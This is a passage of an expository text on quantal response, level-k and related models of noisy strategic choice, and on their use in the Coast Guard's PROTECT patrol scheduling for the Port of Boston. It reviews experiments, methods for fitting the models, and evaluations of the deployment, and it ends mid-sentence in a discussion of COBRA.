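In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), 50 students played three versions once each, for money. In the first, each player earned 80 cents for the better outcome and 40 cents for the worse one. The other two versions changed only what Row earned from Top-Left, to $3.20 in the second and 44 cents in the third.

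| Row's payoff for Top-Left | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Right: Nash | Right: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| $3.20 | 50% | 96% | 87.5% | 84% |
| $0.44 | 50% | 8% | 9% | 20% |

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent. Column's payoffs are the same in all three versions, so Row should choose Top half the time in all of them, however much Top-Left pays. Only Column should react to the change in Row's payoff. In the experiment, almost every Row player chose Top when Top-Left paid $3.20, and almost every one avoided Top when Top-Left paid only 44 cents.

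QRE explains the direction of these departures. In the $3.20 version, Row is indifferent only if Column chooses Right seven times in eight. A noisy Column won't choose Right that often, so Top is the better choice for Row. Row therefore chooses Top more than half the time, which gives Column a reason to favour Right.

But the standard logit version doesn't explain how large the departures were. If both players have the same λ, the QRE probability of Top in the $3.20 version peaks at about 85%, when λ is about 3 (with payoffs in dollars). Column would then choose Right about 70% of the time. In the 44-cent version, the probability of Top never falls below about 35%, compared with the observed 8%. Matching both observed figures in the $3.20 version would require Row's λ to be about six times Column's, although Goeree and Holt assigned the roles at random.

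Level-k does better here. A level-1 Row player expects Left and Right to be equally likely, so Top is worth $1.80 on average and Bottom only 60 cents. A level-2 Column player expects Top and chooses Right. A group of mostly level-1 and level-2 players would make almost exactly the choices observed. That makes sense for a game that people play only once, since they have no chance to correct their beliefs. Goeree and Holt favour explanations of this kind, including one in which each further step of reasoning about what the other player expects adds more noise.

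The effect shrinks with repetition. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng, Lian and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which people played similar games for many rounds and chose the high-payoff option about 59% to 64% of the time. QRE tended to overestimate the effect in these experiments, so some researchers added risk aversion to the model.

Leng and colleagues then had students at Tsinghua University play the $3.20 and 44-cent versions for 50 rounds. In the $3.20 version, Row players were on average only three percentage points from an even split, but in one session Column players chose Right 71% of the time. An ordinary QRE can't produce this combination, because Column has no reason to favour Right unless Row favours Top. Leng and colleagues could fit the results by assuming that players also got some satisfaction from the other player's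 losses. They suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's point of view, but the experiment didn't test this directly. A defender's model fitted to American students may not describe attackers from elsewhere.

### Noisy choices or wrong beliefs

QRE assumes that players have correct beliefs but choose with noise, while level-k assumes that they respond exactly to mistaken beliefs. The two models' predictions often go in the same direction, as in matching pennies, but Goeree and colleagues describe a pricing game in which they differ.

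Two firms each choose a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit. The other must match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. Each firm wants to undercut the other, so the Nash equilibrium is 60 whatever the fraction is. When the fraction is 0.8, being undercut costs little, and level-k and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) both predict high prices. Level-1, level-2 and level-3 firms choose 133, 132 and 131, and the average QRE price is 128. The average price in the experiment was 121.

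When the fraction is 0.2, levels 1 to 3 choose 90, 89 and 88, while the QRE average is 78. In the first round, the average price was 88, as level-k predicts. Prices then fell as players learned, and Goeree and colleagues report an average of about 69 for this version. Level-k can't easily explain this fall, because each further step of reasoning lowers the price by only about 1. The QRE prediction was still 9 too high, but its λ came from an earlier experiment with a different game and wasn't fitted to these prices. Level-k therefore seems better for predicting a first attack by someone who has to guess the defence, and quantal response for predicting attackers who have had time to learn.

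There are also games where the problem is the assumption that players have correct beliefs. *S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) describes one with three options, R, B and Y. The table gives one player's payoff for each combination of choices, and the game is the same for the other player.

| Own choice | Other chooses R | Other chooses B | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 80 | 10 |
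| B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Y | 80 | 100 | 40 |

People chose B 88% of the time. B can't be the most common choice in any QRE where better options are always more likely to be chosen, whatever the value of λ. If B were the most common, Y would have a higher expected payoff than R, so people would choose Y more often than R. But whenever Y is more common than R, Y also has a higher expected payoff than B, so people would choose Y more often than B too.

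The players' beliefs explain the puzzle. On average, they expected the other player to choose R 25% of the time, but the true figure was 6%. Given their beliefs, B was worth 81.6 and Y 81.2, so B looked slightly better. Their mistake was in what they expected, as in level-k. But level-k fails in another pair of games, where it predicts identical choices and people chose quite differently. When Goeree and García-Pola asked players what they expected others to do, the answers contradicted both models in every game they tested.

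M equilibrium, which Goeree and Louis proposed, makes weaker assumptions about both choices and beliefs. Given their beliefs, players choose better options more often, but the theory doesn't specify by how much. Their beliefs can be wrong as long as those beliefs rank the options in the same order as correct beliefs would. M equilibrium has no λ to estimate, and it predicts a range of choices and beliefs instead of a single set of probabilities. Goeree and Louis tested it on five versions of matching pennies for which Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predict no change from one version to the next. People's choices did change, and stayed within the range M equilibrium allows.

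Goeree and García-Pola object that M equilibrium gives up too much precision to achieve this. A defender would have the same complaint. If the guard is always at A in the two-target game, the payoff ranking implies only that B attracts more than half of the attacks, so the average loss could be anywhere between 2 and 4. Since the minimax plan loses 2.67, the defender still wouldn't know whether to leave the guard at A.

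## Fitting a model to observed choices, and what the fit can show

Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models all have parameters that the theory doesn't specify, such as the share of players at each level or the precision λ. An analyst has to estimate them from observed choices.

### From a record of choices to an estimate

The analyst needs a record of choices and the payoffs that went with them. The experimenter sets the payoffs in a laboratory, but in a security game the analyst works them out from the coverage and a guess at what each target is worth to the attacker.

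Suppose the defender in the two-target example guards A 80% of the time and the attacker knows this. Attacking A is then worth 1.6 and attacking B is worth 3.2. Under the logit rule, the probability of an attack on A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.6λ)).

If the record shows 31 attacks on A and 69 on B, the probability of that record is

L(λ) = P^31 × (1 − P)^69.

L is the likelihood, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the λ that makes it largest. Here L is largest when P equals the observed share, 0.31, which gives λ = ln(69/31)/1.6, or about 0.5. The record is about 1,600 times as likely with this λ as with a coin-tossing attacker, and about 440 times as likely as with a λ of 1.

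Even with a hundred attacks, the 95% confidence interval for λ is wide, running from about 0.24 to 0.76. That rules out posting the guard permanently at A, which beats the minimax plan only if λ is below about 0.17, but it determines the best coverage only roughly.

When the record covers several situations, the analyst multiplies their likelihoods. In a model with levels, the probability of each choice is an average over the levels, weighted by the share of players at each one. Such cases usually have no formula for the maximum likelihood, so a computer searches for it.

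If a model gives zero probability to even one observed choice, the likelihood of the whole dataset is zero. In 82% of the games that Wright and Leyton-Brown collected, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to a choice that somebody made. To include Nash equilibrium in their comparison, they therefore had to assume that players sometimes choose at random, and the best-fitting share of random choices was well over half.

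### Testing on games left out of the fit

A flexible model can fit a set of choices closely by matching their random variation, and then predict new choices badly. Analysts usually guard against this with cross-validation. They divide the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine, score its predictions on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once.

*Beyond Equilibrium* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2010) used this method to compare QRE, level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal level-k. Quantal level-k, which comes from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 paper, combines levels with noise. The data came from six published experiments with 75 games and 6,974 choices. Quantal level-k predicted significantly better than every other model on all but two of the datasets.

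That study split the data by individual choice, so a model could learn from some people's choices in a game and predict other people's in the same game. In their later comparison of 142 games and 13,863 choices, Wright and Leyton-Brown held out whole games. This is closer to the problem of a defender who wants to predict how attackers will respond to an untried coverage.

The table shows how much more likely the observed choices were under each model than under random choice, for an average held-out tenth of the data. A margin of 90 means the choices were 10^90 times more likely under the model.

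| Model | Fitted parameters | Margin over random choice (power of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 0 and 1 only, with noise | 2 | 87.4 |
| Cognitive hierarchy without noise | 1 | about 90 |
| Quantal level-k, up to level 2 | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.5 |
| Quantal level-k, up to level 3 | 7 | 113.5 |

The margins are enormous because each one is the product of about 1,400 choices. Quantal cognitive hierarchy typically gives the option a person chose a probability about 1.2 times as high as random choice does. In a game with three options, as most of these were, that is about 40% instead of 33%. The model is useful for forecasting how a large group will divide among the options, but it is poor at predicting what one person will do next.

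The seven-parameter model had the highest average score, but its score varied much more with how the data were divided. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore recommend the two-parameter model. They also found that a model's rank on the training data matched its rank on the test data only 45% of the time. One model ranked fifth on the training data and fourteenth on the test data.

### Why levels and noise work better together

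Neither noise nor levels of reasoning was enough alone. Models based only on noise predicted better than models based mainly on levels in five of the datasets, and worse in five others, including the combined one.

Quantal level-k has both, but its estimates looked odd. Level-1 players had a λ of about 0.16, while level-2 players acted as if level 1's λ were only 0.05. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players really expect a mixture of level-1 players and random ones. Quantal level-k can't directly represent that mixture, so it exaggerates the noise at level 1.

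Quantal cognitive hierarchy builds the mixture into the model. Players above level 0 have the same beliefs about others' levels as in the ordinary cognitive hierarchy, but they respond to those beliefs with noise and account for the noise in lower-level players' choices. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution and everyone above level 0 has the same λ, the model has only two parameters, λ and τ.

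Adding noise can change which target a player prefers. In the version of the two-target game where the attacker can't observe the guard, with τ = 1.12, a level-2 attacker thinks that 47% of defenders are at level 0 and 53% at level 1. Without noise, all the level-1 defenders guard A, which brings its coverage to 0.76, so the attacker chooses B. With λ = 0.5, only 73% of level-1 defenders guard A. A's coverage falls to 0.62, below the two-thirds at which the targets are equally attractive, and the level-2 attacker chooses A 57% of the time.

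Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated the value of 1.12 from the combined data, along with a λ of 0.20 for payoffs in cents. With that λ, a player picks an option worth 10 cents more than the alternative about 88% of the time. They also estimated that a third of all players are at level 0, although many earlier studies had assumed that almost nobody was. For cognitive hierarchy without noise, they estimated τ at between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the default of 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggested.

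Wright and Leyton-Brown think people may really behave non-strategically this often. But a large level-0 group can also be a sign that the model has left something out, because any choice the higher levels can't explain looks random.

### Noise that changes from game to game

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two options for each player. Each participant played 20 different games online, with a new opponent each time and no feedback between games. They trained a neural network to predict the choices from the payoffs, without any theory of behaviour, and used its accuracy as a benchmark. They scored each model by its improvement over random guessing, as a percentage of the network's improvement.

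Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model with level-1 reasoning, noise and risk aversion scored 82%, and a level-2 model that also let players misjudge how noisy others' choices are scored 86%. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Zhu and colleagues report that QRE also reached 86% with the same additions, and that level 3 scored half a percentage point more. So it made almost no difference whether the modelled players reasoned two steps ahead or all the way to an equilibrium, as long as the model had the right kinds of noise.

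When the researchers let a neural network set the amount of noise separately for each game, the level-2 model scored 96%, which closed most of the remaining gap. People chose more noisily when the two players' best possible payoffs were further apart, when payoffs varied more, and when the game took more steps of reasoning to solve. They chose less noisily when one equilibrium gave both players their highest payoff. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into a complexity index. People took somewhat longer over games that scored high on it and, in a second experiment with 500 new games, felt less sure of their choices.

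A fitted λ therefore describes the situation as well as the person. An attacker who chooses carefully between two targets may choose much less consistently among twenty. A defender who makes the patrol schedule more complicated may therefore change the λ that the schedule relies on.

These games differ importantly from a defender's problem because Zhu and colleagues left out every game without a pure-strategy equilibrium, an outcome where neither player would gain by switching to another action. The simultaneous-move version of the two-target game has no such equilibrium, because the attacker always wants to be where the guard isn't. The stakes were also tiny, with a bonus of at most 50 cents.

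### Careless or weakly motivated

Doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ, so an attacker with a λ of 0.5 who values two targets at 8 and 4 chooses each with the same probability as an attacker with a λ of 0.25 who values them at 16 and 8. The second attacker wants the targets twice as much and makes errors twice as large. The defender therefore cannot distinguish a careless attacker with strong motives from a careful one with weak motives, however many attacks are recorded. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to infer goals from imperfect behaviour.

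Varying the coverage solves only part of the problem. If A is worth v to the attacker and B is worth w, the logarithm of the odds of attacking A instead of B is

λv(1 − x) − λwx.

An analyst can estimate λv and λw separately by comparing attacks at different values of x. Their ratio shows how much the attacker values A relative to B, but λ cancels out, so the overall strength of the attacker's motives remains unknown. Models such as SUQR, which fit separate weights to coverage, reward and penalty, have the same problem with the overall size of the weights.

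This doesn't affect predictions of the next attack under similar conditions, because the choice depends only on the product of λ and the payoffs. It matters when the defender changes the payoffs by an amount that doesn't scale with them. Suppose a new law lowers each attacker's payoff from capture at A by 2. The law deters the attacker with a λ of 0.25 only half as much as the other, even though the two had behaved identically before.

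Paying participants real money doesn't settle which payoff scale to use either. In 2010, Wright and Leyton-Brown tried fitting a single λ to all six experiments after converting the payoffs to their average value in cents. QRE then predicted very poorly, but it did well when they instead rescaled each game's payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

### Errors that can explain anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that QRE can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as players choose every option at least occasionally and the analyst may choose any errors that average zero. The analyst needs to drop only one half of the logit rule's assumption that errors are independent and come from the same distribution. The errors can be independent with different distributions, or correlated with the same distribution.

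Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how to construct such errors when one option is worth 1 and another is worth 2. The better option has no error, while the worse option's error is +2 nine times in ten and −18 the tenth time, which averages zero. The worse option therefore seems worth 3, and the player picks it, 90% of the time. Other error values would produce any other percentage.

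A perfect fit to one game is therefore no evidence for QRE unless the analyst restricted the errors beforehand. Most studies restrict them by using the logit rule, which can exclude most patterns of behaviour when there are three or more options. But Haile and colleagues point out that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of an experiment, which lets the model adjust to each one. They also cite an auction study by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey that tested and rejected the hypothesis that one error distribution could explain all the versions.

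*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* replied to an earlier draft of this critique. Goeree and colleagues agree with the mathematics but argue that errors like the ones above make no economic sense. They propose restricting the choice probabilities directly. Players must choose every option with some probability, which must change smoothly with the payoffs and rise with that option's own payoff. They must also choose better options more often than worse ones.

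These rules exclude most combinations of choice probabilities in some games, without specifying any distribution. In one version of matching pennies, where a single outcome pays Row 9, they allow only a sixth of all combinations of the two players' probabilities. If that payoff falls to 0, they allow a different set, and the only combination in both sets has each player choosing each action half the time. Data from the two versions can therefore contradict the theory even if the errors differ between versions.

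The reply works as long as players choose better options more often. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for ordinary reasons. If the errors for one option vary widely, people may choose it more often than a better option with small errors. An example could be a symbolic building that most attackers ignore and a few value above everything else.

Both groups favour comparing behaviour across games. Haile and colleagues show that, if the distribution of errors stays the same, a change in payoffs must shift choices in a predictable direction. In the two-target example, moving some coverage from A to B can't reduce the share of attacks on A. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a statistical test of this kind that doesn't require the analyst to choose a distribution. A defender who has kept the same coverage for years can't make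 this comparison.

### No information at the safest coverage

At the minimax coverage of 2/3, attacking either target is worth 8/3. The logit rule then gives each target a probability of one half, whatever λ is. The likelihood of any record of n attacks is therefore (½)^n for every λ, so even a thousand attacks would not help the defender tell an attacker who chooses at random from one who calculates almost perfectly.

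Other noise models have the same problem. In any model that follows the rules of Goeree and colleagues, players choose equally valuable options equally often. If attacks at this coverage were clearly uneven, the most likely explanation would be that the defender had misjudged how much the attacker values the targets.

To learn λ, the defender has to observe choices between options that differ in value. Under the logit rule, each attack adds

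d² × P(1 − P)

to the statistical information about λ, where d is the difference in value between the two targets. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the total. The table shows how many attacks the defender would need at different coverages to match the accuracy of the earlier estimate, if the true λ is 0.5.

| Coverage of A | Difference in value | Attacks needed | Average loss if λ = 0.5 | Average loss to a best responder |
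|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0 | no number is enough | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.72 | 0.64 | about 550 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 100 | 2.70 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4 | about 33 | 3.52 | 4 |

The defender therefore has to leave the safest allocation to learn, and learning faster risks a larger loss. If λ is 0.5, the defender loses about 3.7 more in total over a hundred attacks at a coverage of 0.8 than under the minimax plan. Moving to 0.72 afterwards saves about 0.06 per attack, which makes up the difference after about 67 more attacks. Against a best responder, the defender loses an extra 53 over the same hundred attacks and cannot recover them.

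A defender can limit that loss by returning to the minimax coverage early. If the first ten attacks all hit B, a λ of 0.5 is already hard to believe, since an attacker with that λ would do this only about 2.5% of the time. A defender who switches back then will have lost about 5 more than necessary. This works only if the attacker isn't choosing targets to mislead the defender.

In a port or an airport, even a short experiment of this kind may be unacceptable. Old records can sometimes replace it, if staff shortages or an earlier schedule changed the coverage and attackers knew about the change. A low-value target can also help. Suppose there is a third target worth 1 to both sides. The minimax plan leaves it unguarded, because a best responder would still prefer the 2.67 available at A or B. An attacker choosing at random would attack it a third of the time, one with a λ of 0.5 about 18%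 of the time, and a very careful one almost never. The defender could therefore learn something about λ from how often the third target is attacked, without moving the guard.

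## Computing a defence against a noisy attacker: patrols in the Port of Boston

Once a defender has settled on a value for λ, the next step is to choose the coverage. Suppose there are M guards, and target i has coverage x_i. If the attacker goes there, the attacker expects a payoff of U_i(x_i) and the defender expects a payoff of D_i(x_i). The defender chooses the coverages that maximise

Σ_i P(i) · D_i(x_i),

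where P(i) is the probability of an attack on target i under the logit rule. The coverages can't add up to more than M. Extra coverage at one target has two effects. It reduces the expected damage from attacks there, and it drives some of those attacks to other targets.

### The best coverage with two targets

In the two-target example, the defender wants the lowest expected loss. If P is the probability of an attack on A, that loss is 4x + P(8 − 12x). Setting its derivative to zero gives

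P + λ(8 − 12x) · P(1 − P) = 1/3.

Under the logit rule, P depends only on the product λ(8 − 12x), so the equation determines that product, which is about −0.34. Solving for x gives

x ≈ 0.67 + 0.028/λ.

The formula holds as long as x is at most 1, which requires λ to be at least about 0.085. Against an even noisier attacker, the guard should stay at A permanently. At the best coverage, the attacker hits A about 42% of the time, whatever λ is, and the defender loses about 0.028/λ less than under the minimax plan.

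| Coverage of A | Attacker the plan is meant for | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss to a best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | best responder | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.72 | λ = 0.5 | 2.57 | 2.61 | 2.88 |
| 0.95 | λ = 0.1 | 2.39 | 3.27 | 3.80 |
| 1 | coin-tosser | 2.39 | 3.52 | 4 |

If λ is 0.5, a defender who knows this loses only 0.06 less than with the minimax plan, while a defender who plans for random attacks loses 0.86 more than with the minimax plan. Overestimating the attacker's precision does much less harm. A defender who plans for a λ of 0.5 and meets an attacker with a λ of 0.1 gives up 0.18.

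### Searching among many targets

The problem is harder with many targets because the defender's loss is not a convex function of the coverages. If it were convex, any allocation that no small change could improve would be the best overall, and a computer could find it by repeatedly making small changes that reduce the loss. The loss in the two-target example isn't convex either, but it has only one low point. With more targets there may be several, and the search can stop at one of them even though a very different allocation would be better.

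*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple remedy called BRQR, for "best response to quantal response". It runs the downhill search from 300 random starting points and keeps the best result. Using more starting points makes it more likely that one leads to the true optimum, but does not guarantee it.

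The alternative from Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*, is to ask a series of yes-or-no questions. In the two-target example with λ = 0.5, the first question could be whether any coverage brings the loss down to 2.65. Under the logit rule the loss is a fraction, with the weights exp(λU_i) in both the numerator and the denominator. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, turns the question into whether some x satisfies

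e^(4(1−x)) · (8(1 − x) − 2.65) + e^(2x) · (4x − 2.65) ≤ 0.

At x = 0.72 the left side is about −0.29, so the answer is yes. With 2.6 in place of 2.65, the left side is positive for every x, so the lowest possible loss is between 2.6 and 2.65. Each further question halves the remaining interval. Starting from an interval 15 wide, 11 questions are enough to find the lowest loss to within 0.01.

This removes the fraction and leaves a sum with a separate term for each target, but each term is still curved. PASAQ, the algorithm that the Coast Guard later used, replaces each curve with a chain of short straight segments. Yes-or-no variables ensure that each segment is full before the next begins. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem that commercial software can solve to optimality.

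Yang and colleagues also developed an exact method, GOSAQ, which changes the variables so that each question becomes convex. It works well if any guard can go to any target. Real schedules are more restricted, since an air marshal who lands in one city can't board the next flight in another. With such restrictions, GOSAQ lost its guarantee and its running time grew exponentially with the number of targets. PASAQ handled 200 targets with 12,000 permitted assignments in under four minutes.

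Yang and colleagues compared the algorithms on 50 random games for each setting. BRQR's results worsened quickly as the number of targets grew, and increasing the starting points from 20 to 100 barely helped. With more than ten segments per curve, PASAQ did almost as well as the exact method. Yang and colleagues also proved that PASAQ's error shrinks in proportion to the number of segments, but the constants in the proof grow exponentially with λ and the size of the payoffs. With payoffs like Boston's, the guaranteed maximum error would be far larger than any possible payoff, so the tests are better evidence of accuracy than the proof.

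### From airports to a harbour

Security agencies had used Stackelberg games for several years before anyone modelled the attacker as noisy. In *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond*, Shieh, An and colleagues describe three earlier systems that all assumed a perfectly rational attacker. ARMOR has scheduled road checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. IRIS has assigned US federal air marshals to flights since 2009. The Transportation Security Administration adopted GUARDS, initially on trial, to divide its staff among many kinds of airport security activity.

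The Coast Guard wanted something similar for its harbour patrols, which can't watch every ferry terminal and fuel dock all day. According to Defense Media Network's *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*, Coast Guard planners considered every port in the country as a test site and chose Boston for its fairly simple geography and its mix of critical infrastructure. *From airports to ocean* (2011) reported that a two-month trial of the new system, PROTECT, began there on 4 April 2011. An and colleagues believe PROTECT was the first real security system to use a quantal response model.

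### Turning the port into a game

The researchers first tried to let a patrol boat travel from any target to almost any other. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, and the boat crews felt micromanaged. The researchers then grouped nearby targets into nine patrol areas. A patrol starts and ends at the base area and must finish within a set time, such as four hours. In each area the crew does one of several activities, such as questioning people, observing or just passing through. One sample patrol left the base at 3 p.m., visited areas 5, 6, 8 and 9, and came back the same way.

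Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker, so coverage in PROTECT depends on both how often a crew is there and how effective its activity is. If a defender gains 150 from stopping an attack on a target and loses 50 from a successful one, an activity that works half the time gives an expected payoff of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 50 = 50. A contractor's risk analysts set the real values for Boston based on economic damage, injuries and deaths.

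The number of possible patrols grows very quickly with the time allowed, so PROTECT shortens the list. It merges patrols that visit the same areas in a different order, with the same activities in each, and drops any patrol if another protects every area at least as well and at least one area better. The researchers call the remaining patrols "compact strategies". An and colleagues report that, for patrols of up to 90 minutes, this cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and running time from 30 to 11 seconds. They couldn't solve the game for longer patrols without these steps.

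PASAQ then calculates the probability of using each compact strategy. To produce a schedule, the program draws a strategy according to those probabilities, then picks one of the matching routes and a starting hour at random. A Coast Guard officer can accept the schedule or add constraints and run the program again.

Merging routes assumes that the order of visits doesn't matter. That is reasonable for an attacker who learns the long-run frequencies and then commits to a target, but less so for one who watches from the waterfront, waits for the boat to leave and then attacks. An and colleagues left this kind of real-time surveillance for future work.

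For simplicity, the attacker in the Boston game also gains exactly what the defender loses, which wasn't true in the earlier airport systems. The Coast Guard planned to relax this assumption later. Until then, the attacker's mistakes in the quantal response model could only reduce the defender's losses, so the game left out the case in which a noisy attacker is more dangerous than a rational one.

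### Choosing λ without any attacks

Boston had no record of terrorist attacks from which to estimate λ, so the researchers looked at how the modelled attacker would behave at different values, given Boston's payoffs. At a λ of 4, the attacker concentrated on a single target, almost like a best responder. At 0.5, the attacker chose almost at random. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, and the team settled on 0.5 to 4.

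They then computed a patrol plan for each of several values in that range and tested every plan against attackers whose λ was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 4. The plan for λ = 1.5 had the best average result, so PROTECT used 1.5.

The same procedure, applied to the same range of λ but with the payoffs of the two-target example, selects a λ of about 2.2, which means a coverage of 0.68 at A. The figure of 1.5 is therefore a compromise that suits Boston's payoffs, not an estimate of how carefully terrorists choose. It also depends on treating every value in the range as equally likely, for which there was no evidence. In the two-target example, the selected plan reduces the defender's average loss per attack by only about 0.01 compared with the minimax plan.

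Yang and colleagues estimated a lower λ, 0.76, from people who played the attacker in an online game with payoffs on a similar scale. Boston's planners assumed an attacker about twice as precise as these players. That seems sensible, since someone planning a real attack has more time and more at stake, and in the two-target example overestimating precision does less harm than underestimating it. But it was a judgement, and An and colleagues described the choice of λ as a complex issue that needed more work.

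### Simulated attacks on Boston

An and colleagues compared PROTECT's plan with the minimax plan, a plan that spread patrols uniformly, and a plan that assumed random attacks. They used Boston's payoffs and simulated attackers with λ between 0 and 6. The uniform plan and the plan that assumed random attacks did well when the attacker was random, but much worse as λ rose. PROTECT's plan beat the minimax plan for λ from 0.5 to 4.

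The simulated attackers all followed the logit rule, so this result shows that the plan can tolerate a wrong value of λ, but it doesn't test whether real attackers choose this way. Against a perfect best responder, no other plan can do better than the minimax plan if the crews carry it out exactly.

Patrols don't always go as planned, because the Coast Guard sometimes has to pull a crew away for other duties. An and colleagues therefore let the actual coverage of each target differ from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2 and let the attacker respond to the actual coverage. Both plans did worse, but PROTECT's plan now beat the minimax plan at every λ they tested, including those above 4. A minimax plan makes several targets equally bad for the defender, so a random error is likely to leave at least one of them with too little coverage, while PROTECT's plan usually has only one worst target.

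The two-target example suggests that some of this advantage is unrelated to the attacker's psychology. Suppose the actual coverage of A can be anywhere within 0.1 of the plan, and the attacker is a best responder who knows the actual figure. Planning for 2/3 then gives an average loss of 2.97, while planning for 0.72 gives 2.95. The lowest loss is 2.93, at a planned coverage of 0.70. Too little coverage at A adds twice as much to the defender's loss as an equal excess, so aiming a little high reduces the average loss even against an attacker who never makes mistakes. A fairer comparison for PROTECT would have been a minimax plan that allowed for the crews' errors.

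An and colleagues also tested an attacker who misjudges the coverage. These errors helped PROTECT's plan, because they sometimes drew the attacker away from the worst target, but they did little for the minimax plan, under which the most exposed targets are all equally bad for the defender. In a third test, they added random errors to the attacker's payoffs. Both plans then did better, since the attacker no longer wanted exactly what would hurt the defender most, and PROTECT's plan still outperformed the minimax plan.

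### What the Coast Guard observed

Before PROTECT, the Boston patrols followed a weekly pattern, with many on one day and few on another. On some days crews visited high-value areas less often than lower-value ones. Afterwards the quiet day disappeared, and the more valuable areas got more visits all week. Defense Media Network reports that the station also exceeded its required number of visits without extra boat hours or crews. The 60-day schedule also made rest, training and boat maintenance easier to plan.

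These are real improvements, particularly against an attacker who watches for a quiet day. But any program that randomised the patrols and gave more weight to valuable areas would have removed the pattern, even if it assumed a perfectly rational attacker. The comparison therefore supports randomised scheduling in general but provides little evidence about quantal response.

Some officers doubted that the schedules were working. One noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. When 60 starting times are drawn at random from 24 hours, about 1.9 hours go unused on average, so two missing hours are what one would expect. Another officer thought the patrols weren't random because they kept returning to one area, which turned out to be worth about ten times as much as the areas they rarely visited. The researchers prepared a briefing on probability for the crews. Adding constraints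 to correct these apparent faults could have brought back the patterns that the program was meant to remove.

The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers, the Adversarial Perspective Team, assess the port from a terrorist's point of view before and after the change. The team concluded that deterrence had improved. Its assessment addresses deterrence more directly than a count of visits does, but An and colleagues give no figures, and the team was not independent of the project. Its advice had helped persuade the researchers to replace the rational attacker with a noisy one. It had also given the boat crews better guidance on patrolling, so the improvement could have come from the guidance as much as from the schedule.

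The same problem affects the reports of illicit activity. There were no documented reports before PROTECT, and afterwards crews reported some, which An and colleagues count in the system's favour. Local businesses remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be "everywhere, all the time". More reports may well mean crews were looking harder, but they could also reflect better record-keeping or more crime. We might even expect a strong deterrent to reduce reports. Smugglers and trespassers also may not choose targets the way terrorists do.

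The evaluation had no comparable port as a control and recorded no terrorist attack on Boston before or after the change. Without attacks, nobody could check how often attackers would choose each target or whether a λ of 1.5 was roughly right. A trial that alternated between PROTECT's schedule and a minimax schedule would have separated the effect of the attacker model from the effect of randomising, but it would only have measured how the schedules looked to mock attackers employed by the Coast Guard.

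### After Boston

The Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success, and in February 2012 the researchers turned to New York, a larger and more complicated port. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, Station Boston was still using PROTECT that August, and tests were under way in New York and in Los Angeles and Long Beach before a planned release to the whole service. In their 2013 article, An and colleagues still described New York as a test and said that extending PROTECT to other ports would depend on its outcome. There is no record in these accounts of the wider release taking place, or of results from New York like those from Boston.

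## Limiting the loss when the attacker model is wrong

A wrong λ could do only limited harm in the Boston game, because the attacker gained exactly what the defender lost. In most security games the two sides value the targets differently, so an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender more than the attacker's best response would. Some researchers therefore looked for plans that limit the damage from any mistake, instead of trying to predict mistakes.

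### When the attacker's mistake is expensive

Suppose the attacker in the two-target example still values A at 8 and B at 4, but the defender now loses 6 from a successful attack on A and 12 from one on B. B might be a little-known chemical store. If the guard is at A two thirds of the time, both targets are worth 2.67 to the attacker. The standard Stackelberg calculation assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that suits the defender, which is A, so it predicts a loss of 2. The usual justification is that the defender could make A the attacker's better target by guarding it very slightly less. But an attacker who went to B anyway would give up almost nothing, and the defender would lose 8 instead of 2.

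The minimax plan guards A only a third of the time and loses 4 whichever target the attacker chooses. That loss doesn't depend on the attacker model being right, but it is twice the loss expected under the standard plan against a best responder.

Pita, Jain and colleagues proposed a compromise called COBRA in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010). It assumes that the attacker may choose any target worth within ε of the best one, and it selects the coverage that gives the defender the best result if the attacker chooses whichever of these is worst for the defender. With ε = 1, the defender lowers the coverage of A to 0.58. B is then worth 1 less than A to the attacker, so COBRA excludes it from the targets the attacker may choose. The defender loses 2.5 if the attacker goes to A.

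COBRA also allows for attackers who misjudge the coverage. People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to treat them all as equally likely, and they are slow to abandon this starting point. Psychologists call this anchoring. With one guard and two targets, COBRA assumes that the attacker sees a coverage of

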